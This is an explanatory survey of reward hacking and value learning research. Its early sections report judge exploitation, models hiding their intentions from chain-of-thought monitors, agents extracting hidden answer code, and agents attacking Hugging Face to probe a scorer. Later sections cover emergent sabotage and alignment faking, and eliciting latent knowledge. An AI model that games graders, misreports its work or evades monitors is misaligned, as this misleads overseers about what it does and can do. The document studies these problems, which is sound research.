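Over-optimization doesn't always follow the same curve, and some imperfect scores do no measurable harm. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small models to solve school mathematics problems. An AI judge decided whether each solution was correct without seeing the right answer. The table gives results for the smaller model (0.5 billion parameters) on problems it had not trained on.

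| Judge | Accuracy before | Accuracy after 150 steps | Accepted before | Accepted after 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, 1 billion parameters | 33% | 2% | 62% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 33% | 9% | 68% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 33% | 25% | 57% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 33% | 33% | 47% | 58% |

The weakest judges ended up accepting everything, and accuracy collapsed. With the strongest Qwen judge, accuracy didn't change, but the judge still became less informative. It accepted 16 percent of wrong answers at the start and about half by the end. It accepted one solution from the larger model in which every step was right except the last, which added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 instead of 41.

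These results show little or none of the initial improvement in Gao and colleagues' curve. Average accuracy never rose by more than 4 percentage points in any of the 12 combinations of model and judge. Wang also trained both models with a reward for answers that were actually correct. The larger model, with 1.5 billion parameters, then gained 5.4 points, which suggests that the judges were the reason it hadn't improved before. The smaller model showed no clear gain even with the correct reward, so we can infer little about the judges from its lack of improvement.

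A judge's errors may also do no harm because the model never finds them during training. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied judges that sometimes mark worthless answers, such as a single opening bracket, as correct. They identified 14 kinds of worthless answer, which a small language model produced only 19 times in total in 174,760 attempts. When they trained the model without first changing that rate, it did not exploit any of the judge's errors.

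The researchers then added a step before the main training that taught the model to produce worthless answers more often. After this, the model exploited a judge in 12 of 21 runs on hard problems, but in none on easy ones. One judge almost never accepted worthless answers, and the model never exploited it.

For each kind of worthless answer, Lyu and colleagues calculated its "exposure", which is how often the model produced it multiplied by how often the judge accepted it. Suppose a model writes 256 answers in each training step. A worthless answer that it produces 2 percent of the time and the judge accepts 60 percent of the time earns about 3 rewards per step. One that it produces 0.2 percent of the time earns only about 0.5, even if the judge always accepts it. In all 12 runs where the model exploited the judge's errors, it first exploited the kind of answer with the highest exposure.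 The kind that the judge accepted most often came first in only 6 of those runs.

Problem difficulty matters because this kind of training compares each answer with other answers to the same problem. On a hard problem, a worthless answer may be the only one the judge accepts, so training strongly reinforces it. On an easy problem, the judge also accepts several correct answers, so training reinforces the worthless one less.

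Lyu and colleagues also ran a small test of patching. In each of four runs, they added a rule that rejected one kind of worthless answer, and the model then exploited another kind. This resembles the nearest unblocked strategy problem, but in three of the four runs exposure predicted which kind the model exploited next, whether or not it was similar to the blocked one.

So an error in a score is harmful only if the search can find the answers it affects. This is reassuring for modest training on problems a model can already solve, but less so for harder problems or longer training. These runs lasted only 300 steps, and a more capable model might produce kinds of answers that nobody thought to test.

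### Agents that cheat on tests

Many AI systems now work as agents, which take a series of actions to complete a task such as fixing a program. Developers often score them with automatic tests instead of a judge's opinion. A test of whether a program works is more reliable than a judge's rating of an essay, but an agent that can run programs may also be able to interfere with the test.

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI trained a reasoning model on coding tasks, and it learned to pass tests without writing working code. A second model, used as a monitor, could often catch this by reading the first model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting. The researchers then penalized the first model in training whenever the monitor flagged its reasoning. A little of this training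 helped, but with too much, the model learned to exploit the monitor as well, by leaving its intentions out of its reasoning while it continued to cheat.

Agents can also exploit a grader while improving themselves. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes agents that revise their own instructions to score better on a set of tests. The agents that exploited the grader scored 100 percent on a set about analyzing contracts, including a case that was impossible to pass honestly. With the same instructions but no access to tools, the score was 68.1 percent.

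Cheating can make it hard to measure what a frontier model can do. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates advanced AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. It counts exploiting a bug in the test or using a forbidden strategy as cheating. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

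| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it doesn't consider any of these figures robust. Leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, and 270 hours is far beyond the range in which METR's tests are reliable. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says this did not change its conclusions. OpenAI also acknowledges cheating in its system card, a document describing the model, according to *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026).

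The next month, about 700 OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by a wish to understand how the test's scorer worked rather than to steal the answers. The test accidentally included impossible tasks, and the agents given them were looking for another way to get a passing score.

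### Does cheating reveal what a system values?

Training reinforces whatever earns a reward, so the model that learned to apologize could have done so without knowing that a reward model existed. Its behavior shows what training selected for, which may differ from any goal the model has. The results of the training experiments can therefore be explained without assuming that these agents value high scores above everything else.

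The agents' behavior in the Hugging Face attack is stronger evidence of something like a goal, because they reasoned explicitly about the scorer and worked for days to deceive it. But several explanations fit this behavior. The agents might have cared about the score itself, learned a general habit of finding any way to pass, or treated passing the test as their assigned task. METR notes that the wording of a task and the prompts in the agent software can affect how often a model cheats, which would be surprising if cheating depended only on a fixed goal.

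*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat and then trained it on real coding tasks where cheating was possible. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in ways the training had not rewarded. It cooperated with malicious users, pretended to share its developers' aims and tried to sabotage research on AI safety.

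The researchers then repeated the training with instructions that described cheating as acceptable. The model still learned to cheat, but the wider misbehavior largely disappeared. Two models can exploit the same score and behave very differently elsewhere, so exploitation alone doesn't reveal what a model values. The experiment also shows that reward hacking can affect behavior far beyond the task where it began. But the researchers had supplied the information about cheating, so the result doesn't show how often this would happen in ordinary training.

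The cause of the agents' attack on Hugging Face is still uncertain. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to investigate whether such misbehavior can be traced to particular training runs and whether developers' planned remedies would address it.

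## Can an AI learn what is valuable from labeled examples?

The reward models in those experiments learned only to score answers. Soares considers a more ambitious approach, inductive value learning, in which people label outcomes in the world as good or bad and the AI generalizes to unlabeled outcomes.

The approach starts from the agent Soares described earlier, which predicts and rates the outcomes of its possible actions. The agent extracts labeled examples from certain observations and certain changes to its model, then adjusts its ratings of other outcomes to fit the labels. For instance, if people label a recovered patient as good and a patient with hidden symptoms as bad, the agent should also lower its rating of plans to hide the symptoms of patients it has never met.

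Mistakes matter more in learning values than in recognizing cats. A cat recognizer that mistakes a fox for a cat mislabels one picture, but a value learner uses its ratings to choose which outcomes to bring about, which exposes it to Goodhart's Curse.

The agent might also have a reason to stop learning. Suppose it currently gives high ratings to animatronic figures that imitate happiness, and predicts that further labels would lower those ratings and lead it to build fewer figures. It would then rate removing its own learning mechanism as a good plan. Soares wants the agent to rate such plans poorly from the start, but he wrote in 2015 that nobody had a complete proposal for this.

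### Labels that fit the wrong rule

Even an AI that keeps learning might learn the wrong rule. Soares imagines a training set in which people give high ratings to real cases of human happiness and low ratings to real cases of pointless suffering. The labels are all correct, but the simplest rule that fits them may be that human-shaped things proclaiming happiness are valuable, and this rule also favors animatronic figures. Soares calls this problem "unforeseen inductions". He thinks people could easily forget to include an animatronic figure with a low rating, because it would seem too obvious to mention.

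He compares this to a well-known parable about a program that learned to detect tanks hidden in woods. The photographs of empty woods came from a sunny day and those with tanks from a cloudy day, so the program learned to recognize brightness. In Taylor and colleagues' version, the program had to distinguish Soviet tanks from American ones, and the Soviet tanks were in the sun. They also repeat a similar story that the computer scientist Tom Dietterich told them about his laboratory, where a program appeared to identify insects on microscope slides very accurately. It was using the size of the bubbles in the slides, which depended on the day each slide was made.

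In Soares's version, the tank program did very well on photographs its makers held back for testing. Those photographs came from the same two days as the training photographs, so the test could not reveal the mistake.

Researchers call this kind of misleading pattern a spurious correlation. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) measures its strength by the fraction of examples on which the wrong rule and the right one agree. If the fraction is 0.95, then 50 of every 1,000 examples contradict the wrong rule, and a learner can use them to reject it. If the fraction is 1, as in the tank parable, the correlation is complete, and more examples of the same kind won't help the learner tell the two rules apart.

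### Asking about the differences that matter

An AI could notice that its examples leave a question open and ask people to settle it. Soares calls this ambiguity identification. In the tank parable, the program would notice that its examples included no tanks on sunny days and ask how to label one.

Taylor and colleagues discuss KWIK ("knows what it knows") learning, in which the learner keeps a list of every rule that fits the labels so far. It classifies a new case only if all those rules agree, and otherwise asks a person. If the right rule is on the list, the learner never makes a mistake, because a unanimous answer includes the right rule's answer. It also asks at most N − 1 questions if the list starts with N rules, since each answer eliminates at least one.

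An AI may need an impractical number of labeled examples to learn what is valuable. Suppose outcomes differ in 20 yes-or-no features, such as whether the people in them have brains and whether it is windy. If the AI assumes that value depends on exactly one feature, there are only 20 possible rules, and it needs to ask about at most 19 outcomes. But if any combination of features might matter, two rules can agree on every labeled outcome and still disagree about any unlabeled one, so the AI has to ask about all 1,048,576 combinations.

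A shorter list may leave out the right rule, and the remaining rules can then all give the same wrong answer. Taylor and colleagues reported in 2016 that efficient KWIK methods existed only for simple sets of rules. Bayesian methods, which assign probabilities to the rules, have a similar limitation. They can represent uncertainty about how much brightness matters only if they include brightness as a variable.

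Soares imagines an AI that has learned from labeled examples of happy people. It spends a week asking its operators about wind patterns and another week asking about elevation. By the time it asks whether the people need brains, the operators have lost interest. People find it obvious that brains matter more than wind, but the examples don't contain this information. The AI might get it from a good model of its operators, which would mean learning from people's behavior as well as their labels.

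### Concept extrapolation

In AXRP's 2022 podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong describes an AI whose training images show smiling people with the word "happy" written on them and unsmiling people with the word "sad". In these images the writing always matches the face, so the AI's reward could refer to either one. The AI then gains the ability to change the writing, and could put "happy" on a picture of someone miserable.

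Armstrong uses the term "model splintering" for cases where the features that defined a goal no longer occur together. Concept extrapolation means extending the goal sensibly to the new situation. He proposes that an AI respond to splintering by generating several possible interpretations of its reward.

The number of candidates could be enormous. Armstrong describes images of one handwritten digit above another, where two zeros are labeled "zero" and two ones are labeled "one". People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but each curve of either digit would also be enough on its own to classify the images. Unlabeled images can help by showing which features vary independently. If some have a zero above a one, the AI has to choose between the top and bottom digits. It can ignore the possibility that only the upper left curve matters unless it sees digits that are half zero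 and half one.

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee et al., 2022) describes a similar method, which learns several rules that all fit the labeled examples but give different answers on new, unlabeled ones, then uses a few extra labels to choose among them. Lee and colleagues tested it on data altered so that an unintended feature always matched the label. For example, one set of bird photographs showed waterbirds only on water and land birds only on land, so a program could get every label right by looking at the background. Lee and colleagues think the method learned quickly from the extra labels because it had found a small, varied set of rules.

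Armstrong's company, Aligned AI, built an algorithm called ACE and tested it on CoinRun, a simple video game. An agent trained on CoinRun can learn to go to the lower right of the screen instead of getting the coin, because the coin is always there in training. According to Fortune (2023), ACE detected that the coin was somewhere else in new levels and formed a hypothesis for each goal. It needed 50 examples with the coin in different places to learn that the goal was to get the coin. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) reports that a version for classification matches or outperforms earlier methods on several tests where two features always occur together in training, as the coin and its location do in CoinRun.

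These results show that an AI can recover the intended rule when its labels fit more than one, at least when the choice is between a few simple features. But the results depend on having the right unlabeled examples. *Unraveling the Key Components* found that methods like that of Lee and colleagues are highly sensitive to the distribution of the data. An AI that has never seen or imagined a convincing animatronic figure would have no reason to check whether it counts as a person.

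Armstrong doesn't claim to have solved the general problem. In *Value generalisation Theory of Change* (2026), he still lists solutions to the problem's main components among the things he hopes a new research program will produce.

### When the model of the world changes

An AI may also replace the concepts people used to state its goal. Soares gives the example of programmers who want an AI to make diamond. They have an atomic model of physics, so they label each training outcome with the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. They also write a tool that finds the atoms in the AI's model of the world.

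The AI later discovers nuclear physics. Its new model contains protons, neutrons and electrons, with no separate entry for atoms, so the tool finds no carbon anywhere. If the new physics is right, every plan now scores zero, including the diamond factory. Suppose the AI still assigns a one-in-a-million chance to a theory in which fundamental carbon atoms are hidden somewhere, and a search for them would produce 1,000 units of diamond if the theory were true. The search has an expected score of 0.001, which is more than zero, so the AI abandons the factory and starts searching.

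People would say that a nucleus with six protons is what they had always meant by carbon. Ontology identification is the problem of getting an AI to make this connection, where an ontology is the set of things that a model of the world contains.

de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, introduced the problem and proposed a partial solution. His idea is to translate states of the new model into states of the old one and then apply the old utility function. If φ(r | s) is the probability that new state s corresponds to old state r, the value of a new state is:

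U_new(s) = Σ_r φ(r | s) · U_old(r)

To find φ, de Blanc also uses a second translation in the opposite direction. With both translations, one can predict the effect of an action by translating a new state into the old model, predicting what happens there, and translating the result back. A good pair of translations gives nearly the same predictions as the new model, both about what happens next and about what the agent's sensors will detect. Predictions made by going from the old model through the new one should likewise nearly match the old model's. The method searches for the pair of translations that minimizes the sum of the KL divergences between these predictions.

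He tested this on an agent that thinks it is in a corridor with four locations and wants to stand at the right end. The agent can move left or right and can see whether it is at either end. It then discovers that the corridor has five locations. The table gives the translation de Blanc's program found and the resulting values. The last column applies the same translation to a different goal, standing in the third location.

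| New location | Corresponding old location | Value if the goal was the right end | Value if the goal was the third location |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The method gives the natural answer for the original goal. For the other goal, it sends the agent to the fourth location, because the old third location was next to the right end. This is correct if the programmers wanted the agent to stand one step from the right end, but wrong if they wanted it to stand two steps from the left end. They had no reason to specify which they meant when they used the old model, and it can't be inferred from the structure of the two models.

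De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. Soares suggests that an AI might instead use its methods for learning about the world to infer what people had labeled. Whenever it found a better model of the world, it would work out again what the labels referred to. He expects this to require models that describe the world at several levels, since people rarely think about their surroundings in terms of atoms.

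Sometimes an old concept splits into several new ones, as in Armstrong's example of temperature, which became both a precise quantity in physics and a separate concept of how hot or cold people feel. Before scientists distinguished the two, someone who asked for a warm room didn't need to say which one they meant. Armstrong doesn't think there is a hidden true essence of human values that would settle every such case, though he gives historical examples of concepts that people extended well, such as when they extended "all men are created equal" to votes for women.

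### Goals about the world and goals about sensors

An AI's designers could avoid ontology identification by defining its goal in terms of what its sensors detect, because the sensors stay the same when its model of the world changes. De Blanc rejects this because people care about the world, and a sensor reading is only a proxy for it. A sufficiently intelligent AI could also take control of the sensors.

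Taylor and colleagues use the example of an AI that should put a sandwich in a room. Its training data comes from a camera, a scale and a person who presses a button when there is food. The AI could produce the same readings as a real sandwich with a printed picture, a rock of the right weight and a trick that fools the person, so it can't tell from the training data which outcome people want.

Taylor and colleagues suggest defining the goal as similarity to a known example. Someone puts a real sandwich in the room, and the AI records the state G that its model assigns to the world at that moment. A function φ reduces each state to a short list of important features. The utility of a state S is −‖φ(S) − φ(G)‖², which is highest when its features match those of G.

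The features therefore have to separate real sandwiches from fake ones. If the AI chooses features that help it predict future observations, they will probably distinguish a real sandwich from a picture of one, because moving the camera would reveal that the picture is flat. But this fails if the AI connects its sensors to a virtual world that always shows a sandwich, because no action it could take there would reveal that the sandwich is fake.

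Taylor and colleagues tentatively propose requiring features that change slowly. Just before it enters the virtual world, the AI could still look around and find no sandwich, so its features are far from those of G. Suppose the distance is 10 and the features can move by at most 1 at each step. One step later, the distance is still at least 9, so the virtual sandwich scores badly. But this requirement might only delay the problem, because the features could still reach G after ten steps. Taylor and colleagues say that the idea needs more work.

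Armstrong is more hopeful. He concedes that "make videos of happy people" will always fit a set of videos better than "make people happy" does. But he thinks an AI with a good model of the world would find the second interpretation without much difficulty, because real happiness explains the videos far better than stock prices or the moons of Jupiter. If so, people might only have to rule out the first interpretation. He strongly believes this but has not proved it.

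### Eliciting latent knowledge

An AI that can predict the effects of a trick must have some information about the trick in its model, and people might be able to ask for it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), studies this possibility using the example of an AI that protects a diamond in a vault.

The AI has a model that predicts what the camera will show, given the video so far and a possible series of actions. People judge whether the predicted video looks good, and the AI searches for actions that lead to videos that look good. Some of those actions might protect the diamond, but others might tamper with the camera so that the diamond still appears to be there after a thief has taken it. To predict the video correctly in that case, the model must somehow represent the tampering.

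ARC considers training a "reporter", an addition to the prediction model that answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" People label the answers in simple cases where they are sure what happened. ARC compares two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator finds the prediction model's information about the diamond and puts it into human terms. The human simulator predicts what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as the answer.

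Both reporters give the same answers in every simple case, so the labels fit both equally well. If people mislabel some cases, the human simulator fits the labels better because it reproduces their mistakes. But when the AI tampers in a way people wouldn't notice, the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

One remedy would be to get better labels by having a person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label what really happened. Suppose people could think of 100 flaws in the camera's software, and the operator exploits one of them. An observer who considers only a few of the others would be wrong about what happened, and so would a reporter that simulates the observer.

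ARC's counterexample is a reporter that does the best reasoning possible with human concepts. It checks for all 100 flaws, finds the ninth and answers correctly throughout training. Later the AI tampers with the camera using a fact about transistors that no person understands. The reporter finds none of the 100 flaws and reports nothing wrong.

Another remedy is to penalize features that a human simulator would probably have. The table gives four of ARC's proposals and a counterexample to each.

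| What to penalize | Why this might favor honest answers | How a dishonest reporter could still win |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | Translating a few concepts seems simpler than simulating a whole person | In a large enough prediction model, translation is more complicated than simulation |
| Computing time | The prediction model has already done most of the work that translation needs | The training questions may be easy enough for simulation to be cheap |
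| Using results the prediction model computes late | Whether the diamond is there can be known before the final video | The reporter can answer as soon as it is clear that people will believe the diamond is safe |
| Working with many prediction models | Translation depends on the details of one model, whereas simulation needs only the video | The reporter can check for the expected model and give nonsense answers with any other |

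ARC rejects a proposal if it can describe even one plausible case in which the proposal fails, so its counterexamples don't show that training would usually produce a human simulator. ARC uses this strict standard because methods that work on today's systems might fail suddenly on more capable ones. It found the counterexample about computing time the least conclusive, and left open whether a clever set of questions could make answering honestly take less computation than simulating a human. In 2021 it hoped to make significant progress by the end of 2022, toward either a solution or a clear understanding of why the problem is hard.

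Experiments have since tested easier versions of the problem. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) provides tasks with several imperfect measurements of an outcome. Two rules fit the trusted examples equally well, one that predicts the measurements and one that predicts what really happened. Daniels and colleagues tried ACE on these tasks in 2025 and report competitive results, although ACE did not use the untrusted measurements available to other methods. This is progress on choosing between rules that fit the same labels. But the researchers who built the tasks knew how the tampering worked, whereas ARC is most concerned about tampering that no person could explain.

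### Would different learners find the same concepts?

All these obstacles would be smaller if AIs used much the same concepts as people do. The alignment researcher John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis holds that the structure of the world leads a wide range of learners to converge on certain concepts.

The argument is that most details of a thing don't affect anything far away from it. A person can predict whether a table will hold a cup from a few facts about the table's shape and strength, without knowing the position of every atom in it. Any efficient learner that deals with tables, whether a person or a machine, would benefit from storing those few facts together. De Blanc relies on a similar assumption when he says that we can expect two models of the same reality to resemble each other.

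If the hypothesis is true and people value things that correspond to natural concepts, labels only have to point to concepts of happiness or diamonds that the AI already has, which might take few examples. A change in the AI's understanding of physics would also be less disruptive, because an AI that discovered protons would still find a concept of diamond useful. Honest reporters would be easier to train too, since translating between the AI's concepts and similar human ones is simple.

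Some evidence from trained networks supports convergence. Huh, Cheung and colleagues argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that as models trained on images and models trained on text improve, the two kinds increasingly agree about which things are similar. But the agreement reached only about 0.16 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the paper left open whether this was a strong result. People also produced the data the models learn from, so some of the agreement might come from people and not from the structure of the world.

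ARC's report gives a reason for doubt. Researchers who look inside a large language model recognize some of its computations but fail to recognize many others. ARC thought such models might mostly use human concepts that nobody has located yet. It also thought some of their thinking might be alien, with no short explanation in human terms, and that such thinking might become more common as the models surpass human abilities.

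Convergence alone would not solve ARC's problem, either. "The diamond is in the room" is a natural concept, but so is "a person would believe that the diamond is in the room", and any AI that deals with people has a use for both. The same is true of happiness and the appearance of happiness. An AI could share all of these concepts with people and still pursue the wrong one.

A system can agree with people about ordinary cases and still disagree with them about extreme ones. Taylor and colleagues imagine a system that learns what a screwdriver is from 10,000 examples of screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects, and then makes whatever it most confidently classifies as a screwdriver. The result may be a strange object unlike any of the examples, so the system had no label showing that such an object isn't a screwdriver. Image classifiers have this weakness, and Taylor and colleagues note that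 even classifiers trained on many such strange cases can still misclassify new ones.

Two systems could therefore agree about every screwdriver in a hardware store and still disagree about whether an object that one of them would build is a screwdriver. Huh and colleagues compared systems using ordinary pictures and captions, so their results don't test for this. If Carlsmith is right that many people's ideal futures would be acceptable to others, some of people's concepts must still match fairly well far from familiar cases. But people share much more with each other than their training data, so the same may not be true of an AI and a person.

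Taylor and colleagues suggest giving the AI a conservative concept, which covers only unambiguous screwdrivers. It should be narrow enough to exclude the strange objects, but not so narrow that only the original 10,000 qualify. They don't know whether there is a principled way to draw this line. The line would be harder to draw for a goal such as curing a disease, where the best treatment may be unlike any that people have seen.

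## Can an AI infer what people value from their behavior?

People's behavior contains information about their values that they might never think to put in a label. For example, anyone who watched people for a week would learn that brains matter more to them than wind, even though nobody tells a new colleague this.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers an agent's goals from its behavior. In ordinary reinforcement learning, programmers supply a reward function, which assigns a number to each step the agent takes, and the agent learns behavior that earns a high total. In IRL, an AI observes the behavior and looks for a reward function that would explain it. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) describes three algorithms for this, all of which assume that the agent's behavior is optimal for its reward function.

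### Many goals fit the same behavior

Suppose a woman can reach her office by a direct road, which takes one step, or through a park, which takes two. She always walks through the park. Let p be her reward for the park and w her reward for arriving at the office, and suppose that each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by 0.9. The direct road is then worth w, and the park route is worth p + 0.9w. If she is rational, p + 0.9w is at least w. This means that p is at least 0.1w, which is true for many values of p and w.

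| Park (p) | Office (w) | What this would mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | She likes her job but enjoys the park enough to arrive later |
| 1 | 0 | She cares only about the park |
| 0 | −1 | She dislikes her job and is putting off her arrival |
| 0 | 0 | She cares about neither, so any route would do |

All four explanations predict the same walk, but an AI that could offer her something new, such as a month away from the office, would need to know which one is right. Ng and Russell call this problem degeneracy. They suggest choosing the reward that makes the observed behavior better than the alternatives by the widest margin. If p and w must both lie between −1 and 1, the margin p − 0.1w is widest when p is 1 and w is −1. An AI using this rule would conclude that she loves the park and hates her job, although nothing she did shows that she hates it.

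Watching her in other situations would help. If the park closed and she took the direct road instead of an equally long detour, w could not be negative. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch generalize this idea in *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They show that if people maximize their reward plus a bonus for varying their actions, an observer can work out the reward, up to a constant that doesn't affect any choice, by watching the same person act under two different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments.

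### Separating values from mistakes

Inferring people's values from their behavior requires knowing how they turn values into actions, including the systematic mistakes they make. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) describes a game in which a child points at one of two trays, one with five treats and one with two, and receives the treats from the other tray. Three-year-olds often point at the five treats, even though they understand the rule. An AI that assumed such a child was choosing well would conclude that the child prefers two treats to five, and watching more rounds would make it more confident.

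*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) examines what an AI could learn if it made no assumptions about how rational people are. The paper divides a person into a reward function R and a planner p, whatever process turns the reward into behavior. The AI observes only the behavior, p(R). The table gives four explanations for a man who takes an umbrella whenever it rains.

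| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Rational: he takes the action with the highest reward | Staying dry is good |
| Anti-rational: he takes the action with the lowest reward | Staying dry is bad |
| Indifferent: he takes an umbrella in the rain whatever his reward is | Zero for everything |
| Greedy: he takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever he in fact does, 0 for anything else |

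No amount of watching can rule out any of these. Every possible reward function fits his behavior, because the indifferent planner would act the same way with any of them. Armstrong and Mindermann also apply an earlier theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues about regret, which is how far a result falls short of the best one possible. Whatever the AI does for the man, he might have a reward function that makes the AI's regret at least half the worst possible regret.

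The anti-rational planner is a good description of a child who wants more treats but always points at the larger tray when pointing at it gets the child fewer. An AI therefore can't assume that people never act this way, even though it sounds absurd.

### Why simplicity doesn't help

When several explanations fit the same evidence, scientists usually prefer the simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple explanations of people's behavior leads to the wrong ones, where an explanation's complexity is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

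Suppose the shortest program that reproduces everything the man does is a million bits long. Any planner and reward that fit his behavior cannot together be much shorter, because running the planner on the reward reproduces the behavior. The indifferent and greedy explanations need only that program and a few extra lines of code, so they are almost as short as an explanation can be.

A realistic explanation would also have to record which of his actions were mistakes, and how serious they were. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. The effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a realistic explanation would have to get such details right. If these details added 10,000 bits, and the AI halved an explanation's probability for every extra bit, it would consider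 the realistic one practically impossible.

Favoring simpler explanations also doesn't help an AI tell a realistic explanation from its exact opposite. Reversing both the planner and the reward leaves the behavior unchanged and adds only two minus signs, so the reversed explanation is almost as simple. An AI that thought a reward R and its opposite −R were equally likely would be indifferent to every outcome, because the two would cancel out.

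The strange explanations are close to the shortest possible in any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. The claim that realistic explanations are longer is only a conjecture. Its main support is that judgments of rationality vary between cultures, between people and even within one person, which suggests that these judgments contain information that isn't in the behavior. A proof would need a formal definition of a realistic explanation, and Armstrong and Mindermann point out that such a definition would probably solve the original problem.

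### How accurate do the assumptions have to be?

People infer each other's preferences every day, and they often agree about what someone prefers. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about values and rationality that they did not learn from observation alone. They call these "normative assumptions" and hope that an AI with a small set of them could learn the rest from data.

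The most common assumption in IRL is that people are noisily rational, or Boltzmann-rational. The probability that someone takes action a is proportional to

e^(β · Q(a))

where Q(a) is the value of the action and everything that follows from it, and β measures how reliably the person picks better actions. If β is 1 and one of two actions is worth 1 more than the other, the person takes the better action 73 percent of the time. This assumption excludes the anti-rational and indifferent planners immediately.

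*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) examines how wrong such assumptions can be before the AI learns the wrong reward. If the AI assumes perfect rationality, any error in that assumption can lead it to the wrong reward. Assuming noisy rationality leaves much more room for error. Even if people don't follow the assumed formula, the AI will learn a reward with the same best behavior as the true one, as long as people sometimes take every action and the best action is always the most likely one.

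This is good evidence that modest assumptions are enough, but the result has two limits. First, many people fail the condition in some situations, like a child who usually points at the larger tray. Second, the best behavior according to the learned reward is guaranteed to be right only in the environment where the AI observed people. Skalse and Abate prove that none of the standard assumptions can extend this guarantee to environments where actions have different effects. This would be a problem for an AI that could reorganize the woman's life, but not for one that only imitates her walk to work.

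The standard assumptions also require the AI to know exactly how people discount future rewards and what effects their actions have. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that even small errors about these things may cause large errors in the inferred reward. In 2022 Skalse and Abate had presumed that the resulting errors would be small. Their later paper measures the distance between two reward functions from 0 to 1, where 0 means that they rank all possible behavior identically. However small the error in the discount factor, they cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the inferred reward and the true one, and they consider 0.5 very large.

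For example, suppose a reward function gives someone 90 for entering a room and −100 for leaving it one step later. If each step of delay multiplies rewards by 0.9, a visit is worth 90 − 0.9 × 100 = 0, so the person has no reason to seek out the room or avoid it. An AI that assumes this discount factor can't tell whether the person's reward function contains these numbers or numbers a thousand times as large. But if the real factor is 0.91, the larger numbers make a visit worth 90,000 − 0.91 × 100,000 = −1,000, which could outweigh everything else the person cares about. Nobody knows people's discount factors this precisely, and published estimates vary widely.

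Skalse and Abate also prove that a tiny error in the observed behavior can produce the largest possible error in the reward, but that error may do little harm. If someone chooses tea over coffee 50.1 percent of the time, slightly inaccurate observations could make them appear to prefer coffee. The distance used to measure the error in the reward ignores how strong a preference is, so it counts this as a complete reversal, even though a person who barely prefers tea would lose little by getting coffee.

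All these theorems are about worst cases, and they might not apply if the AI could rule out strange reward functions in advance. No ordinary person has a reward function like the one with the room, so an AI that knew this could ignore that function. But the AI would have to rule out such functions without also excluding the true one, and Skalse and Abate don't think this is straightforward.

### Would unlimited data be enough?

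Christiano, who co-wrote ARC's report on eliciting latent knowledge, considers a version of the problem without practical obstacles, in which an AI has unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations. The AI has to find any reasonable approximation of what the person wants. He calls this the "easy goal inference problem" and thinks it is still wide open.

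A perfectly accurate model of a person would reproduce the person's mistakes, so the usual way of improving a model, making its predictions more accurate, is not enough. An AI that predicted a weak chess player's every move could use those predictions only to play equally weak chess. To do better than the person, the AI needs to know which parts of their behavior to discard. This is possible in chess because the rules define winning, so anyone can check whether a move made winning less likely, but no such rules exist for a whole life. Christiano thinks a principled answer to what the human brain is optimizing would most likely be something like reproductive success, which is not what people want an AI to pursue for them.

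He therefore expects describing people's mistakes to be about as hard as completely describing their behavior. The question of what a person wants, apart from their mistakes, might not even have a well-defined answer.

Asking people about their mistakes would give the AI more evidence. Someone who walks through the park could say whether she likes her job. But Armstrong and Mindermann note that people's reports about their own values can change with details as trivial as the order of the questions, so the AI would still need a way to decide which reports to trust.

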